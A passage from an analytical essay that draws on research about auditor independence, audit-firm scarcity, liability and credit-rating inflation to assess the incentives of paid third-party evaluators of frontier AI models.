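The clearest case is the American government's treatment of KPMG, one of the four remaining large firms. In August 2005, KPMG admitted to a fraud that helped wealthy clients evade taxes. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) sets out the terms of a deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors file a charge but agree to drop it if the firm meets conditions. KPMG had to pay $456 million, close two parts of its tax practice and accept an outside monitor for three years. Prosecutors also indicted nine people, including six former KPMG partners.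 The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG* reported that the firm complied and that prosecutors dropped the charge after the agreement expired at the end of 2006.

A conviction would probably have destroyed KPMG. GAO explains that a firm convicted of a felony loses the right to audit companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Even a charge can destroy a firm if clients expect a conviction, and many of Arthur Andersen's clients had left before a jury convicted it in 2002. Prosecutors therefore had a good idea of what a trial would do to KPMG. In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*, Gonzales (2005) justified the agreement by saying that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and "can even have an impact on the national economy."

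Gonzales did not say that there were too few accounting firms to lose one. Justice Department officials declined to comment when GAO later asked whether the consequences of a firm's failure had influenced the decision. The misconduct concerned tax shelters, and KPMG had not been accused of issuing a false audit opinion. On the day of the agreement, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, declared its continued confidence in KPMG's audits. Its *Board Issues Statement Regarding Oversight of KPMG* noted that the firm audited hundreds of public companies. The case therefore suggests that the authorities will try to keep a scarce auditor in business, but it does not establish that scarcity was their reason.

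The government still punished KPMG. The payment was about three and a half times the $128 million in fees that the firm gave up in the settlement. In terms of the inequality, the government imposed a substantial *L* while preventing *f* from rising to 1.

GAO also estimated what would happen if the smallest of the four firms disappeared. It used a standard index of market concentration, on which American competition authorities then regarded anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The audit market's score would have risen from 2,300 to about 3,000, and many large companies would have had only one or two firms to turn to. A prosecutor could hesitate to cause that even without favouring accountants.

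GAO nevertheless found no significant harm from concentration and recommended no action. In its statistical model, large companies in industries with audit markets 10% more concentrated than average paid only about half a percent more in audit fees. Most of the people it interviewed about audit quality thought quality had improved, although four, including some academics and a former regulator, worried about the effect of having so few firms. This is good evidence against the fear that four firms would overcharge. It is weaker evidence about *f*, because neither fees nor general opinions of quality measure how many clients would leave an auditor caught misreporting.

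Better evidence on that question comes from Japan, where investors had almost no chance of suing an auditor successfully. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, studied ChuoAoyama, PricewaterhouseCoopers' Japanese affiliate, whose auditors had taken part in a huge accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Regulators suspended the firm for two months in 2006, and about a quarter of its clients left. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, presumably because they had more to gain from a credible auditor. Clients that stayed did not have to explain their business to a new firm at a time when many others were looking for one. Japan's professional body for accountants also discouraged rival firms from poaching clients.

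The firm closed in 2007, after accounting irregularities came to light at another client. Reputation therefore mattered without liability, but only a quarter of clients left after one very public scandal and an unprecedented suspension. Murase, Numata and Takeda report in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* that sensitivity to reputation declined after the firm's collapse, which left Japan with one fewer large auditor. We would expect this decline if scarcity lowers *f*, though other things also changed in Japanese auditing at the time.

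A later scandal at KPMG produced an even weaker response. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, giving teams a chance to alter their files beforehand. McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, found that clients named at the resulting trial became more likely to leave, but they detected no such increase across KPMG's other clients. Those clients may have thought the scandal had little to do with them because it involved no known false opinion on a company's accounts, although it did involve the leaders responsible for audit quality throughout the firm.

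These cases suggest that *f* = 0.5 may make auditors' incentives look better than they are when few alternatives exist. The next table varies *f* for an auditor with five clients and access worth 2. Mandatory audits have *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0, as before, and voluntary audits have *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2.

| Share of other clients lost (*f*) | Mandatory audits, no liability | Voluntary audits, *L* = 10 |
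| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 15% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 22% |
| 0 | Impossible | 23% |

With mandatory audits and no liability, if *f* falls to 0.1, the required chance of exposure returns to 75%. Scarcity allows an auditor to stand up to a client, but it can also protect an auditor that fails to do so. Liability makes the result much less sensitive to *f*, because the auditor has to pay whether or not its other clients care about what it did.

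### Liability and what an auditor can afford to lose

*Auditor Independence, Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Legal Liability* (Acemoglu and Gietzmann, 1998) treats liability as a way for an auditor to commit to independence. In the model, managers can get the auditor to collude because the auditor wants them to reappoint it. Shareholders can't solve the problem with a better contract, since no contract can cover every situation. The prospect of damages makes the auditor's promise not to collude believable. This corresponds to *L* exceeding *q* × (*S* + *A*) in the inequality.

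But an auditor can't pay more than it has. Dye (1993), in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, builds this limit into a model of the audit market. In the model, audit fees reflect both the information an audit provides about the company and a claim on the auditor's wealth, which pays the users of the accounts if the audit turns out to have been substandard. Dye values this claim as an option, an asset that pays out only in certain circumstances, and its value depends on the auditor's wealth. A report from a poor auditor is therefore worth less to its readers than the same report from a rich one, even if both did identical work.

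*L* = 10 may therefore be unrealistic in the worked example. An auditor with five clients worth 1 each would owe damages of twice the value of its entire client base. The exposure chance needed with voluntary audits would rise from 19% to 33% if the auditor could pay only 5, and to 77% if it could pay only 1. Damages beyond what it could pay would not make it more afraid of the payment itself. The largest accounting firms face a similar problem. Officials at some of them and in the insurance industry told GAO that the largest firms had no insurance against the biggest claims, partly because nobody sold it.

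Auditors can also reduce the wealth they have at risk. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicts that when the law first allows auditors to form companies, which shield their personal wealth, the richest auditors will incorporate, take wealth out of their companies and earn higher profits. Dye expects the poorest to earn less than before or leave the market. A large consulting group could do something similar by putting its AI evaluations into a subsidiary with few assets. Readers might see a famous name on the report and assume that the parent's wealth backed it.

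Damages that an auditor can't pay in full may still deter it, because they would force it to close and lose its four other clients as well as its wealth. For the auditor with wealth of 1, exposure then means a loss of 5, and the chance of exposure needed to deter it falls from 77% to 46%. This works only if the authorities would let the auditor fail, and the KPMG case gives some reason to doubt that they would when replacements are scarce. The people who worked there might also start again under another name.

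In the inequality, any increase in liability helps, which may be too optimistic. *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (Rothenberg, 2016) models an auditor that decides how thoroughly to check a company's earnings and loses future business if it misses a misstatement. This loss alone gives it a reason to do careful work. Rothenberg then adds a legal standard, with damages for any auditor that falls below it and misses a misstatement. If the damages are modest, the auditor may choose to do less work than the standard requires and risk paying them, and its audits can then be worse than they would be without liability. The model concerns care rather than honesty, so it does not overturn the last row of the first table. But the same problem could arise with small evaluators, whose limited wealth could keep damages modest even under a strict law.

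## Studies of important clients in company audits

Auditors rarely disclose what they privately think of a client, so researchers look for leniency in what auditors publish. Most study the going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers have good reason to dislike these warnings, and companies that receive one are more likely to change auditor. If depending on a client makes auditors lenient, then among companies in equal trouble, those their auditors depend on most should receive fewer warnings.

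### American offices and their largest clients

Reynolds and Francis looked for this pattern among 6,747 American companies audited by the six largest accounting firms in the 1996 financial year. They identified the local office from the letterhead of each audit report, which gave them 499 offices with between one and 139 listed clients each. For the main test they kept only the 2,439 companies with a net loss or negative cash flow from operations, since a healthy company would not normally be expected to receive a warning. Auditors issued going-concern opinions to 224 of these, or 9.2%.

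Reynolds and Francis compared two hypotheses. If auditors worry most about losing fees, a client that makes up more of an office's work should be less likely to get a warning. If they worry most about lawsuits and their reputation, that client should be more likely to get one, because the failure of a large client attracts more attention and larger claims. Reynolds and Francis cite Wilson and Grimlund (1990) as evidence that damage to reputation can be local. That study found that offices responsible for audits the SEC judged deficient had more trouble keeping and winning clients than other offices of the same firm.

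Their measure of client importance depends mostly on how many listed clients an office has, and much less on whether one of them dominates. They take the logarithm of each listed client's sales, because this correlates highly with audit fees, and then calculate each client's share of the office's total. Taking logarithms shrinks large differences between clients. If an office has ten listed clients, one with sales of $1 billion and nine with sales of $10 million each, the large client accounts for 92% of the sales but only 14% by this measure.

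The statistical model controlled for each company's bankruptcy risk, size, losses and change in debt, for any warning in the previous year, and for later asset sales or new financing that might have reassured the auditor. Clients with a larger share of their office's work were slightly more likely to get a warning. The model estimates that an average distressed company's chance of a warning would rise from 9.2% to about 10.5% if its share of the office's work rose from 8% to 20%. The result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), so it is only weak evidence that auditors are stricter with important clients. It is better evidence that they are not more lenient, because the 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures extends only just below zero.

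Reynolds and Francis also examined accruals, the accounting entries that record income or costs before any cash changes hands. Managers can use them to make a bad year look better or to save some of a good year's profit for later, and a strict auditor gives them less room to do so. Among 4,952 companies, those that made up a larger share of their audit office's work had smaller unexplained accruals, both those that raised profit and those that lowered it. The statistical evidence is much stronger here than for the warnings, but the difference is small. Compared with a company that makes up 8% of an office's work, one that makes up 20% would have unexplained accruals lower by about 0.5% of its assets, against an average of 8.7%. Accruals are also a rough guide to an auditor's behaviour, since a company may have unusual accruals because its business is changing. The model explained only 7%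 of the variation between companies.

Francis sent the draft to the SEC in September 2000, when it was proposing to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. He wrote that there was no evidence that dependence on fees from large clients made auditors lenient. A little over a year later Enron collapsed, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the six firms in the sample. Enron's collapse does not refute the study, because one lenient office would barely change an average across 499. But people who rely on audits may care more about rare disasters than about how auditors behave on average.

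The comparison would also miss leniency that an office showed equally to all its clients. Reynolds and Francis assume that auditors report objectively on their smaller clients, and ask whether they treat larger ones differently.

Important clients also don't end up with their auditors at random, because auditors can resign. *Client Influence and Auditor Independence Revisited* reports that auditors are, on average, more likely to resign from a risky client if it is influential in their office. This reflects well on auditors, but it means that the other studies miss some of the hardest cases, since they cover only the risky, important clients whose auditors were willing to stay.

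### Fee shares before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American companies began to disclose what they paid their auditors in 2001, so later researchers no longer had to estimate fees from sales. Li (2009), in *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?*, calculated the share of an audit office's income from listed clients that came from each distressed company. In 2001, this share had no significant relationship with whether the company received a going-concern opinion. In 2003, the year after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to Enron, companies that provided a larger share of an office's audit fees or total fees were more likely to receive one.

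The change did not last. Kao, Li and Zhang, in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions?*, extended the comparison to 2011 and found little association after 2003. They conclude that Li's earlier study had probably captured the profession's temporary reaction to public scrutiny. Evaluating a reform by its first year or two may therefore mistake a temporary reaction for a lasting effect.

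In *Auditor independence in a private firm and low litigation risk setting*, Hope and Langli (2007) point out another problem with fee shares. A company in trouble takes longer to audit, so its auditor charges more. The company's share of the auditor's income rises in the same year that it becomes likely to receive a warning, so the auditor can look strict towards important clients even if it treats them the same as others. This could account for part of Li's result for 2003. The problem matters less for Reynolds and Francis, whose measure relies on clients' sales.

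Hope and Langli also review earlier studies of fees and auditors' opinions, and most of the larger ones found no evidence of an effect. DeFond and colleagues (2002) found no link between fees and going-concern opinions among 1,158 distressed American companies, and Craswell, Stokes and Laughton (2002) reported similar results for Australia. Two studies with small samples, one Australian and one British, found signs of leniency. In research on accruals, Frankel and colleagues (2002) linked consulting fees to manipulated earnings, but the link disappeared when other researchers controlled for company performance. Chung and Kallapur (2003), who compared each client's fees with its audit firm's total, were among those who questioned the link.

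Most of this evidence comes from countries where investors can sue auditors with some hope of success. If fear of lawsuits keeps auditors honest, the results are weak evidence about evaluators who have no such fear. Two studies address this more directly, one in a country that changed its rules and the other in a country with hardly any lawsuits.

### China before and after its reforms

Chinese audit reports name the individual auditors who sign them, so researchers can measure a client's importance to an individual auditor as well as to an office. Chen, Sun and Wu (2010) measured both in *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*. They studied modified opinions, which are any departure from a clean report, including going-concern warnings. From 1995 to 2000, the more important a client was to an individual auditor, the less likely it was to receive a modified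 opinion. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes had made China friendlier to investors, the relationship reversed. The pattern of regulators' sanctions against auditors supported this result.

The first period is the clearest case in this literature of auditors favouring the clients they depended on. It also suggests that the pressure acts on individual auditors. Chen, Sun and Wu found a similar relationship for 1995 to 2000 when they measured importance by office, but that result depended on the choice of statistical model and sample.

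An important client brings more future fees, but its failure can also bring its auditor a heavier penalty. For the sign to reverse, the expected penalty must have grown with the importance of the client, and by more than the fees did. If the reforms had added the same expected penalty to every audit, auditors would have become stricter with everyone but would still have had the most reason to spare their important clients. In the worked example, *L* would have to rise with the size of the client instead of staying fixed.

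This supports the idea that penalties can outweigh dependence on a client, though the penalties may not have come from lawsuits. China's Supreme People's Court issued rules on compensation for false statements in the securities market only in 2003, halfway through the second period, and lawyers and economists have since disagreed about whether investors can recover money from auditors in practice. According to *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism*, China's limited liability accounting firms shield the partners who did the negligent work as well as their colleagues. Regulators' sanctions may therefore have mattered more to partners in those firms than court awards did.

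The reforms also reached all Chinese auditors at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Anything else that changed around 2001 could have contributed. The second period lasted only four years, and Kao and colleagues' finding suggests the strictness may not have lasted.

Some later work suggests that it did not apply everywhere. *Client importance and audit quality*, by Chen, Li and Chi, used normally confidential data on the corrections that Chinese auditors require before a company publishes its accounts, and found lower audit quality for clients that mattered more to the partner. These corrections reflect the private bargaining between auditor and client, where most concessions presumably happen, more directly than a published opinion does. But an important client with a competent finance department might need fewer corrections.

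Su and Wu (2016), in *Client Following Former Audit Partners and Audit Quality*, found a different sign of favouritism in Chinese data from 2001 to 2013. They studied clients who voluntarily followed a partner to a new accounting firm. The partners were significantly less likely to issue modified reports to these clients than the new firm was to issue them to its other clients in the same year. They were also less likely to do so than partners whose clients had followed them because regulators had punished the old firm. The second comparison is more persuasive because both groups of clients stayed with their partner, but only one did so freely. The partners seem to have favoured the clients who chose to follow them, unless those clients were also financially healthier in ways the researchers could not measure.

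Partners are sometimes stricter with their important clients. *Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner, Office, and Firm Levels* reports that auditors issued more going-concern opinions, and allowed smaller unexplained accruals, as a client's share of the partner's audit fees rose. Measuring how much the signing partner depends on a client therefore does not show whether that dependence makes the audit stricter or more lenient. The consequences of being caught favouring a client probably matter too, but the Norwegian evidence complicates that explanation.

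### Norway, where few people sue auditors

Hope and Langli chose private companies in Norway because they expected auditors there to face unusually little risk of lawsuits or damage to their reputations. Between 1945 and 2005, Norwegian courts heard 40 cases against auditors. Only 12 concerned annual accounts or audit reports, and the auditor lost three of them. Auditors reported on about 1.6 million sets of accounts between 1994 and 2004 alone. They knew the legal risk was small because a professional magazine had published and discussed the cases. A bad audit of a private company also attracts less attention than one of a listed company, so it poses less risk to the auditor's reputation.

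For the main test, Hope and Langli ranked companies by their risk of bankruptcy and excluded the safest 60% and the riskiest 5%. They excluded the riskiest because they reasoned that an auditor has little to gain from sparing a client that is about to fail. This left 42,296 annual observations from 1997 to 2002, 8% of them with a going-concern warning. They then tested whether companies that paid higher fees got fewer warnings, using both the fees themselves and the excess over the fees predicted by the company's size, complexity and other characteristics.

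None of the 16 estimates in the main test linked higher fees to fewer warnings, and following the same companies from year to year showed no significant sign of leniency. The result was the same for other kinds of modified opinion and for the tenth of clients that provided the largest share of their audit firm's fees. A wider test of up to 433,176 observations led to the same conclusion, which addresses the concern that leaving out companies on the verge of failure might have removed the cases that matter most.

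Hope and Langli argue against the possibility that Norwegian auditors were equally lenient with everyone, saying that nobody would then want audits. This is not very convincing, since Norway required every limited company to have one. Their better evidence comes from Eilifsen and Gjesdal (2001), who found that 62% of Norwegian companies that went bankrupt had received a going-concern warning, compared with 40–50% in American studies. Such comparisons between countries are rough, but they don't suggest that auditors in Norway routinely ignored problems.

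Hope and Langli think professional ethics may explain their result. They did not measure ethics directly, and infer its role mainly by elimination, because they chose a setting where lawsuits and reputation should have mattered little. They also cite a survey in which 400 Canadian auditors gave integrity, truthfulness and independence perfect or nearly perfect ratings. The survey shows what auditors believe they should value, but it does not show what they do when a client objects to a report. Still, auditors may well behave better than a model based only on income predicts.

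But the court cases understate the risks Norwegian auditors faced. Between 1994 and 2005, the country's financial regulator carried out an average of 113 on-site inspections a year and withdrew about seven licences a year from a profession of roughly 5,000 auditors. Some auditors may have lost their licences for reasons other than leniency, such as failing to keep up their training. Even so, an auditor was far more likely to lose their licence than to be defeated in a lawsuit. Norwegian liquidators also investigate the auditor's work when a company goes bankrupt, so they had a fair chance of discovering that an auditor had failed to give a warning. AI evaluators face no comparable checks.

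Norwegian auditors also had many clients. Norway had about 141,500 private limited companies in 2003 and 5,154 authorised auditors, or around 27 companies per auditor. In the worked example, an auditor with 27 equal clients, no liability and no valuable access has enough reason to be honest if the chance of exposure is about 4%. The theory therefore does not predict widespread leniency in Norway, even without lawsuits. The study is good evidence that auditors can stay honest without much risk of being sued, but it does not test what happens when they also have few clients.

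The clients were also small. The average company in the main sample paid its auditor about 45,000 kroner a year, or roughly $6,000, and few auditors would risk their careers for that amount. Hope and Langli repeated the test on the 10% of clients with the highest fees, which averaged about $24,000, and again found no leniency. They consider this an important sum for most Norwegian audit firms, but a firm could replace such a client with another local business far more easily than an AI evaluator could replace a frontier developer.

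Both studies come from universities, but the accounting profession has ties to researchers in the field. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG when he wrote to the SEC, and Hope acknowledges support from a Deloitte professorship. These ties are not evidence of bias, and neither sponsor is known to have influenced the results.

### Client shares of 3%, 8% and 20%

The average client share in Reynolds and Francis's sample was 8%, but a few very small offices raised that figure. Among the distressed companies, the median was 3%, and about three quarters were at 8% or below. An office's only listed client counts as 100% under this measure, but such offices probably had private clients too, and each belonged to a firm in which no client exceeded 0.2% of the total. Compared with these office shares, an evaluator with five equal clients would depend on each for 20%.

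A study of mostly small client shares could miss a danger that appears only at larger ones. In the simple model with no liability, where a displeased client is certain to leave, the chance of exposure needed to keep an auditor honest is about 3% for a client share of 3%, about 9% for a share of 8%, and 25% for a share of 20%. If the real chance of exposure is 15%, an auditor does better by being honest for any client share up to about 13%, which covers most of the companies that Reynolds and Francis studied. Researchers would then find no leniency in nearly all of their data, even though an evaluator with five equal clients would have reason to be lenient.

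Reynolds and Francis fitted a single trend across all client shares, so their method could not easily reveal a turning point of this kind. The result barely changed when they excluded offices with fewer than three listed clients. This makes it less likely that the most dependent offices distorted the overall trend, but it does not show how those offices themselves behaved.

An individual partner's position is probably closer to an AI evaluator's, since one person can sign only a limited number of audits and a large client may take up much of their year. The evidence on partners is also the most mixed. Chinese partners favoured their important clients before 2001, when the penalties for doing so were weaker. AI evaluators currently face weak penalties too, but the Chinese partners' clients were legally required to have an audit and numbered far more than five.

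## Studies of credit ratings sold to a few large issuers

Most of the company auditors in these studies had many clients, risked real penalties, or both. The credit rating agencies that rated bundles of mortgages before 2008 had some very large clients and little to fear from the courts. Of the cases researchers have measured, their ratings are probably the closest parallel to an AI evaluation that a developer buys.

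### Large issuers, three agencies and weak liability

To create structured debt, a bank combined many loans, usually mortgages, into one deal and sold it to investors in slices called tranches. Losses fell on the junior tranches first, so the senior ones could earn AAA, the top grade. The bank paid for the ratings, most of which came from three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. According to an SEC document quoted in *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015), an agency typically collected its fee only if it issued the rating. A bank that disliked a proposed grade could therefore take the deal, and the fee, to a competitor.

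Investors who lost money had little chance of suing an agency successfully. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, explain that the agencies had persuaded courts to treat ratings as opinions, which American law protects as free speech. An investor had to prove that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and most lawsuits never reached trial.

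SEC staff examined the three agencies for ten months and published their findings in July 2008. According to CFO magazine, 22 banks arranged all 642 subprime mortgage deals in a sample, and 12 of those banks arranged 80% of them, by both number and value. The arrangers also had substantial influence over which agencies rated a deal. Efing and Hau's data cover a wider market with 949 issuers, but the top tenth of each agency's clients still brought it between 54% and 59% of its deals.

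The market for rating subprime deals was less concentrated than frontier AI. The 12 leading arrangers each accounted for less than 7% of the deals on average, while an evaluator with five equal clients would get 20% of its business from each. The rating agencies also earned money from rating ordinary companies.

### How investors priced large issuers' ratings

If investors trust a grade equally whoever the issuer is, two similar tranches with the same grade should pay about the same interest. He, Qian and Strahan tested this in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), using mortgage-backed securities issued between 2000 and 2006. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, large issuers paid more interest than small ones on similar tranches, including those rated AAA. Investors seem to have suspected that large issuers' grades were too generous.

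When the market collapsed, the prices of large issuers' securities also fell further than those of smaller issuers, especially for securities sold during the boom. Investors might have wanted higher interest for reasons other than worse loans, such as doubts about how easily they could resell, so the later fall is useful additional evidence. It is only a rough sign of worse loans, though, because prices in a panic also reflect forced sales.

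The higher interest protected the investors who noticed the problem, but not others who relied on the grade. Efing and Hau cite a count of at least 44 SEC rules that involved ratings in June 2008. A regulator who applies such a rule using only the letter grade doesn't take the higher interest into account. An AI law that accepts an evaluator's approval as proof of safety would have the same weakness, and AI evaluations have no market price that could reveal the doubts of better-informed readers.

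### Better grades for better clients

A large issuer may differ from a small one in many ways besides its value to a rating agency. Efing and Hau therefore measured the business that each issuer gave each agency. For every deal, they added up the face value of all the structured debt that the issuer sold and the agency rated in the six months before and after. The amount of business an issuer gave varied a good deal between agencies. Rabobank gave Moody's about four times as much as Deutsche Bank did, while Deutsche Bank gave S&P more than twice as much as Rabobank did. This variation let Efing and Hau compare how different agencies treated the same issuer, which removes the effect of the issuer's general skill or reputation.

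To score a deal, they converted each tranche's grade into the extra interest investors usually demanded for it and averaged the results, so a lower score means better grades. They controlled for the share of loans at least 90 days behind on payments about nine months later, and for protections such as insurance and cash reserves. The main sample contains 1,404 deal-agency pairs, covering 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, all but 52 of them European.

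An increase of one standard deviation in shared business, to about four times as much, improved a deal's score by 41%. That figure is a logarithmic approximation, and the exact conversion is about a third. By Efing and Hau's figure, the improvement is worth 0.04 percentage points of interest on a typical deal, or about $400,000 a year on a $1 billion deal if investors took the grades at face value.

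The size of the favour varied much as the theory predicts. The estimate is almost zero for a deal with one tranche and more than twice the average for a deal with ten. Complex deals cost more to rate accurately, and outsiders have more trouble spotting a generous rating. The estimated effect was also nearly three times as large in 2004 to 2006 as in the years outside the boom and the crisis. Few borrowers default during a boom, so a generous rating is less likely to embarrass the agency. In the inequality from the worked example, both complexity and a boom reduce *p*, the chance that a false report comes to light.

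A simpler comparison suggests the same. The table shows the average share of a deal that each agency rated below AAA. This share absorbs losses before they reach the AAA investors, so a smaller figure means those investors have less protection.

| Agency | Below AAA, all deals | Below AAA, top 10% of clients | Late loans, all deals | Late loans, top 10% of clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
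| Moody's | 33% | 26% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| S&P | 35% | 28% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Fitch | 24% | 20% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

All three agencies accepted a smaller cushion against losses from their best clients, although more of those clients' loans were late. The figures for late loans cover far fewer deals because most lacked the data.

In its lawsuit against S&P, the US Justice Department cited a July 2004 internal memorandum that gave "Client Value Managers", who looked after commercial relationships, a role in discussions of rating criteria. This suggests how commercial considerations could reach the analysts. Agencies may also have favoured large clients in other kinds of rating. Efing and Hau cite a study by Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez, which found that banks that gave an agency more structured debt to rate also received better ratings of their own creditworthiness. An evaluator's consulting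 or sales arrangements with a developer could therefore influence its evaluation even if the evaluation itself is free.

Efing and Hau's main result could also arise if one agency's method happened to suit a bank's deals, so that the bank got better ratings there and sent it more work. Comparing the same issuer across agencies can't rule this out, and their measure includes business that came after the rating. Even then, agencies would learn that generous ratings bring more work. Overwork is a less convincing explanation. SEC staff found that some agencies had struggled with the growing number and complexity of deals, which could make ratings worse in general but wouldn't obviously favour an agency's best clients.

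The agencies did these favours for clients that made up no larger a share of their business than the clients in the audit studies that found no leniency. Banco Santander, Moody's largest client in the data, accounted for only about 7% of the value of the deals that Moody's rated. Weak liability and a low chance of exposure probably explain part of the difference. Issuers may also value a reputation for leniency, as Frenkel points out, which would help to explain it. Slight favours are also easier to detect in small changes of grade than in going-concern warnings, which an auditor either gives or doesn't.

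More competition does not seem to have made the agencies stricter. Dimitrov and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that the ratings of Moody's and S&P became worse as Fitch gained market share. Competition reduced the income that the two agencies could expect from a good reputation, and gave issuers another agency to hire.

### Ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made it easier to sue the rating agencies. An investor now had to show only that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies. If weak liability had made ratings too generous, stronger liability should have made them more accurate.

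Dimitrov and colleagues tested this on 26,625 rating announcements for bonds of American nonfinancial companies from January 2006 to May 2012. The average grade rose after the Act because companies were recovering from the recession, but the agencies gave lower grades to companies with similar finances than they had before. The odds that a bond with given characteristics was rated speculative, meaning below investment grade, were 1.19 times as high as before the Act.

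Harsher ratings are an improvement if the earlier ones were too generous, so the study also examined later defaults and market reactions. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative grade for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high after the Act. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. A downgrade lowered a bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the Act and 0.65% afterwards. Share prices fell by 2.5% before and 1.2% after, though the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker.

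Stronger liability can produce this result because investors may sue an agency that gave a good grade to a company that later failed, but hardly anyone sues over a bad grade for a company that survived. Suppose a bad grade costs an agency 1 in lost goodwill, and a good grade followed by a default costs it 50 in damages. The agency then expects to lose less by giving a bad grade to any company with more than a 2% chance of default. If damages double to 100, the threshold falls to 1%, and the agency starts giving bad grades to companies it considers fairly safe. Investors can no longer tell these grades from the ones that signal serious risk, so they discount them all.

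Dimitrov and colleagues found that the agencies became more cautious mainly in industries where Fitch had a small market share, so Moody's and S&P had more future income to protect. In other industries the level of ratings barely changed, although Becker and Milbourn's earlier work implies that ratings there had been more generous. The new liability therefore seems to have had the least effect in the industries that most needed stricter ratings.

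The evidence that ratings became less accurate is weaker than the large number of false warnings suggests. Most speculative bonds survive any given year, so by this definition almost every harsh grade counts as a false warning. The sample also contains no investment-grade bond that defaulted within a year, either before or after the Act, so the study could not have detected a fall in the number of dangerous companies with good grades, which is the main benefit one would want from liability. The weaker response to downgrades is better evidence that ratings became less informative.

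Downgrades may have become less informative after the Dodd-Frank Act for reasons other than liability. The Act also removed a rule that had let companies share confidential information with rating agencies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017). Agencies that knew less would issue less informative downgrades, although the agencies expected the change to have little effect. Investors may also have lost faith in all ratings after the financial crisis. But Dimitrov and colleagues found that the effects grew as the Act became more certain to pass, and they found no similar change around the 2001 recession. These checks make the Act a more likely cause, but they can't separate the effect of liability from that of the Act's other provisions.

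Later research also suggests that ratings became less useful, but it does not settle that question. *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings and the Quality of the Corporate Information Environment* (Huang, Svec and Wu, 2019) found that companies became less likely to seek a third rating after the Act, and that third ratings became less informative. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar unrated ones. If the agencies were too cautious, some sound companies borrowed and invested less because they feared another downgrade.

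Pressure on the agencies has not always had this effect. Dimitrov and colleagues cite Cheng and Neamtiu (2009), who found that ratings became more accurate and downgrades more timely after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. These improvements also followed a wave of scandals, so the agencies may have had their own reasons to improve.

The Dodd-Frank reform made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that issuers included in the official documents for a sale of securities. Because there were few agencies, they could resist this provision by refusing to let issuers include their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for structured debt. A legal duty to obtain a report gives little protection if the few qualified suppliers can refuse to write one and the regulator then has to back down. AI evaluators could respond to heavy liability in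 the same way.

### How far the parallel extends to AI evaluations

The evidence that rating agencies favour large issuers comes mostly from structured debt, while the evidence on liability comes from ordinary company bonds. Dimitrov and colleagues warn that their findings on liability may not apply to structured debt, because that market changed too much after 2008 for a fair comparison. Where ratings are badly inflated, pressure to be cautious might make them more accurate. The difference matters for AI evaluators because they would face both the client pressure found in structured debt and the one-sided penalties found in company bonds.

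Credit ratings also have a common scale, which AI evaluations lack. Efing and Hau could compare three agencies' grades for the same deal and then check the loans nine months later. Two evaluators of an AI model may test different abilities, with different amounts of access, and describe the results in words. A researcher who suspected one of favouring the developer would struggle to show that the two reports even disagreed. In this respect AI evaluations resemble the most complex deals, where the agencies favoured their best clients most.

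Defaults eventually expose a bad rating, although a boom can delay them for years. There may never be a comparable check on an AI evaluation, and if harm occurs, investigators may struggle to tell whether the evaluator should have foreseen it. One-sided liability could therefore produce even more defensive caution than it did for bonds. An evaluator that can't easily prove afterwards that its tests were reasonable has reason to add a warning to every report, and readers would soon ignore the warnings.

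Banks and frontier developers can both respond to an unwelcome result by changing the product. CFO reported that SEC staff had observed that arrangers could adjust a deal's structure to get the rating they wanted. A developer can likewise retrain a model or add safeguards after a bad test. An evaluation should encourage changes that make the model safer, but a developer could also adjust the model just enough to pass.

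A bank shopping for a better rating could choose among three agencies, but investors expected a rating from at least one of them. A frontier AI developer can often do without an outside opinion, and it also controls the evidence an evaluator would need. A rating agency can judge a listed company from its published accounts even if the company refuses to cooperate. Efing and Hau cite research in which an agency paid by investors gave timelier and more accurate ratings than Moody's did. An evaluator of an unreleased AI model needs the developer's cooperation, whoever pays for the evaluation.

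## Experiments that change who chooses and pays the auditor

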